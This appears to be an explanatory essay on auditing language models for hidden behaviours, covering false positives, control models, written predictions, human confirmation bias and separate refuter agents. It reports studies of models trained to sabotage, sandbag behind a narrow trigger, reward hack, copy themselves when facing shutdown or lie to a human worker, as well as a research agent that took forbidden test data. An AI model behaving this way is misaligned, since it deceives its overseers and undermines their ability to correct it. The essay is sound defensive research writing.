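| The agent's suspicion | Relation to the true rule | A test that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| flatters people who share creative writing | identical | none |
| flatters poets | too narrow | negative: a novelist also gets flattery |
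| flatters everyone | too broad | positive: someone with a tax question gets an ordinary answer |
| flatters beginners | partial overlap | positive: a beginner with a tax question gets an ordinary answer |
| flatters people who share tax returns | disjoint | positive: the first tax return gets an ordinary answer |

The mistaken verdict "flatters poets" is the easiest to miss, because every poem the agent submits will seem to confirm it. A developer who trusts the report may fix the model's responses to poems and release a model that still flatters novelists.

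Real behaviours can spread beyond the cases that produced them. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models to sabotage Anthropic's work and help normally with everything else, but the models also sabotaged some unrelated coding tasks. "Sabotages Anthropic" therefore described the training accurately but was too narrow a description of the models' behaviour.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) used training data in which fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and other recipes were safe. If a model learned only this pattern, the hypothesis that it "poisons recipes" would be too broad, and a safe chicken recipe would refute it. They also report that some models developed broad misbehaviour that their training data alone would not predict. An auditor can therefore form a hypothesis by reading the data, but still has to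 test where it stops being true.

### Why one alarming answer is weak evidence

As an invented example, suppose 5% of the models an auditor receives have a certain hidden behaviour. The auditor uses a leading prompt, which hints at the behaviour it is meant to reveal. The prompt elicits the behaviour from 90% of affected models, but also from 30% of ordinary ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 50 are affected, and 45 of these show the behaviour. So do 285 of the 950 ordinary models. The chance that a model showing the behaviour is really affected is

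45 / (45 + 285) = 14%.

Now suppose the auditor finds a test that still works on 90% of affected models, but that only 2% of ordinary models fail. The number of false alarms drops from 285 to 19, and the chance becomes

45 / (45 + 19) = 70%.

A stronger leading prompt would hardly help. Even if it produced the behaviour in every affected model, the chance would rise only to 15%. How often ordinary models show the behaviour matters most, and an auditor who tests only the suspect never measures it.

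Three alarming answers to the same leading prompt may be little more evidence than one, because an ordinary model that goes along with a hint once will probably do so again. If the answers were independent, three of them would raise the chance to 59%. If the same models gave alarming answers every time, the chance would still be 14% after a hundred repeats.

Most cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling to estimate how many independent opinions a group of n similar auditors is worth:

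n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The same formula gives a rough idea of what repeated prompts are worth. With a correlation of 0.5, ten repeats count as about 1.8 independent tests, and no number of repeats can count as more than two. A different kind of test, with its own reasons for failing, would add more.

Researchers have misled themselves with leading cues before. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He later studied recordings of the sessions and concluded that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see a similar danger in research on scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. In one experiment they criticise, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions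 after being instructed to. This showed that the model could underperform on request, but it may simply have been following instructions rather than scheming.

### What makes a good control model

A control model is a comparable model without the suspected behaviour. Running the same tests on it gives the false positive rate missing from the calculation, which was 30% for the leading prompt and 2% for the better test.

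Before their audit, Treutlein and colleagues measured sabotage in two ways that resemble these two tests. One grader looked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, and it found some even in the two benign models. The other counted only clear signals, such as destructive actions that no honest mistake could explain. It found none in the benign models, so a single clear signal was far stronger evidence of sabotage than a single flaw.

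The human auditor, who did not know which models were benign, put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. One benign model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, which could have led to a false accusation if the auditor had stopped there. But the auditor found no other clear examples of sabotage in the benign models.

All five models in this audit had received extra training and misbehaved more often in general than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say their auditing agent would have caught the saboteurs without human help if it had compared them with the released version. But the benign models also scored significantly worse than that version, so the comparison would have made them look suspicious too. A better control would be a model with the same extra training but no sabotage.

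In another game, auditors had a control model and still raised many false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to find which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Two of the five were. In the first phase, the team flagged four models, but three were harmless, and it rated each of those three more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. It missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, and concluded that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

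Two of the harmless models had odd habits that made them look suspicious, such as switching languages while reasoning. The third was a small model padded to look larger, so its modest scores may have looked like deliberate underperformance. The control was a copy of that small model, which Cedar's designers had trained Cedar to imitate, so comparing the two could make Cedar look honest but weak. A suitable control would have shown what Cedar could do without sandbagging, but an outside auditor may not have access to one. The designers were also trying to cause false alarms, so the false-alarm rate in this game is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary audits.

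Auditing tools need controls for the same reason. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an existing tool that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. Where the tool missed the real behaviour almost entirely, it named a wrong one more than 95% of the time. An auditor who used it only on a suspect model would get a specific, plausible lead whether or not it was true. Their own tool roughly halves the rate of invented behaviours, but it needs the target's training data and a separate round of training for each target.

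### How the auditor's materials change the result

The same auditor also has to test the control model, using the same instructions and background material. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit tools of the trade* how much the material can matter. They used Petri, a program in which one model invents a scenario, the target acts in it and other models score what happened. One behaviour they looked for was reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks.

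Some auditors received nothing extra. Others received a real codebase, to make their scenarios more realistic, or records of the target's earlier behaviour on a reward hacking benchmark. The table shows average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, from about 20 audits per cell.

| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
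| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the last row, the auditor and the target stay the same, but the score ranges from nearly the lowest possible to nearly the highest. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude either that Grok 4.5 hardly ever cheats or that it cheats constantly.

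Most of the earlier records' effect came from the short benchmark summary supplied with them, rather than from information about the target. The summary alone raised scores nearly as much, probably because it taught the auditor how to set up situations that invite cheating. When Slater and colleagues used a different description of reward hacking, the earlier records no longer had a clear effect. Neither the records nor the summary had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests.

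A higher score could mean that the auditor got better at finding a real weakness, or that its scenarios became more leading. The study can't separate these explanations because it included no target known to be free of reward hacking. The lower scores with a codebase are also ambiguous, because the code may have limited the auditor's ideas or the targets may behave better in realistic settings. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before the main study, which would at least show how much the verdict depends on the auditor.

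### Writing predictions down before the test

An auditor who decides what counts as evidence after seeing the answers can make almost any answer fit. Summerfield and colleagues give an example from a study of models that played chess against a much stronger program. The study's definition of hacking included changing the position of the pieces in the computer's files. It also included unexpected moves, because these might be intended to confuse the opponent, though they may also just be bad moves.

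The auditor who suspects flattery could avoid this by writing down, before any test, that it expects the target to praise a weak poem in at least eight of ten conversations and the control model to do so in at most two. It should also record what it expects for a weak short story, so that if the target praises the story too, the auditor can't later claim that "flatters poets" had always included prose.

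An experiment on human reviewers shows how advance commitments can prevent a misleading conclusion. *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether research advice from a model helped people check the model's answers. In the first wave of participants, people with the advice did significantly worse on all three main measures. The second wave showed no significant difference. The researchers had committed in advance to analysing both waves together, and that analysis found no significant effect. Without the commitment, they could have reported from the first wave alone that AI advice does harm.

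This evidence supports written predictions only indirectly, since none of these studies compared audits with and without them. But written predictions take very little effort, and they produce the records needed to count an agent's positive and negative tests.

### People who become surer of a wrong answer

Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove confirmation bias from an audit. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers each considered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own view, saw an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

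On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73% with the research advice and 74% without it, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding no problem should raise confidence from 75% to 81%. That includes the 70% of wrong answers that the research would not expose, so a rise in confidence in a wrong answer does not by itself prove bias. It is a mistake to treat finding no problem as nearly conclusive, as the same participant did in saying that the answer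 could have been "100% A". People did raise their confidence less when GPT-4 was wrong, which suggests that their research gave them some useful evidence.

The participants were not experts, and GPT-4 is an old model. But a more accurate model could make the problem worse, because reviewers would have more reason to trust it and fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

The human auditor in the sabotage audit may have done better because they read raw transcripts, including many in which the target behaved bizarrely, rather than only checking whether a finished verdict seemed plausible. A sensible precaution is to have reviewers look at some of the evidence, including evidence from the control model, before they learn the agent's conclusion.

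### Giving the refutation to a separate agent

One agent could propose a suspicion and another could try to refute it. The evidence for this approach is promising, but how well it works depends on what the second agent does.

In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5 about similar problems. Half first read a language model's arguments for both possible answers. According to the extended version of their paper, this half moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, but there was no evidence that they were more accurate overall. An agent that always argues the other side may just make a reviewer more doubtful of every answer, including correct ones.

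A refuter is more useful if it can check claims against records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with separate audit agents that can inspect every saved step, run the code and reproduce results. To test them, the researchers took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the auditor, averaged an F1 score of 0.965 with the research records and 0.268 without them. F1 combines the share of altered claims that the auditor caught with the share of its accusations that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

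Half of the claims in this test were false, so an accusation was more likely to be correct than it would be in most real audits. Suppose the auditor catches 96.5% of false claims and wrongly accuses 3.5% of true ones, which would give the same F1 score on this test. If only 5% of claims were false, about 59% of its accusations would be correct. The auditor would still be very useful, but someone would have to check each accusation.

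The planted errors were also misreported results, which are easier to find than a badly designed experiment. In another research agent's records, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. Such an omission may matter more than a wrong number, but no single entry in the record contradicts it.

Audit agents also seemed to help people. Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a research paper. The four with audit agents found an average of 3.5 errors, and the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The comparison was very small, and it doesn't isolate the benefit of the agents because the first group also had more complete records. In one session, an audit agent reported a numerical error but withdrew the claim after a participant pointed to evidence against it, so an audit agent's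 findings may need checking too.

None of these experiments compared a separate auditor with an agent that audits its own work, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from separation. Two agents built on the same model may also miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if two auditors each miss 10% of faults, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 5% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.44. They derive that correlation from a study of nine language-model judges. Those judges came from seven model families, so using another company's model doesn't guarantee independence. The judges graded text rather than auditing models, so the 5% is only a rough guide.

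Fresh starts offer a weaker kind of separation, and they may be part of why Anthropic's pooled agents did better than single runs (42% against 13%). A restart should remove any contaminated evidence along with the agent's current guess. When an audit agent discovered that Queen and colleagues' research system had downloaded forbidden test data, the researchers returned to a checkpoint from before the download and reran the later rounds with stricter controls. If they had kept the files and only told the system to reconsider, it could have reached the same conclusion from the same data.

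### When one success is enough

Positive tests are the right choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous. One clear transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor can justify delaying its release. The auditor doesn't need to know how often this happens or exactly which conditions produce it, so they can search where the behaviour seems most likely. Leading prompts can also help, but the auditor needs to reproduce any discovery without the hint before saying that the model tends to behave this way.

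When a striking example spreads, people can easily confuse what a model can do with what it would do on its own. GPT-4 became famous for hiring a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretending to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The example may show that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would have attempted such a plan unprompted.

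A claim that a model is safe needs a much broader search. If 2,000 independent conversations contain no sabotage, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.15%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case:

(1 − 0.0015)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

At that rate, a million conversations could still include 1,500 cases of sabotage. The limit also applies only to conversations like the ones in the audit. One of the sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' game underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation, so thousands of ordinary questions would not have revealed the sandbagging.

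A model can pass even an appropriate test for a reason unrelated to what the test measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which models had an opportunity to weaken a control over themselves. In one scenario, a model facing shutdown could copy itself elsewhere. Several comparison models got a perfect score because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so they had no reason to copy themselves. Their scores are weak evidence of what they would do if they understood the situation.

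Auditors should therefore report what their tests left out. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors note in each important record whether the observation was complete, what population it came from, and what they excluded and why. They also want auditors to report their false alarm rate alongside the share of faults they catch, since an auditor could catch every fault by flagging every model. For the invented target that flatters creative writers, an honest auditor might report that the target praised weak poems far more often than the control model did, and that the audit tested no other kind of writing.
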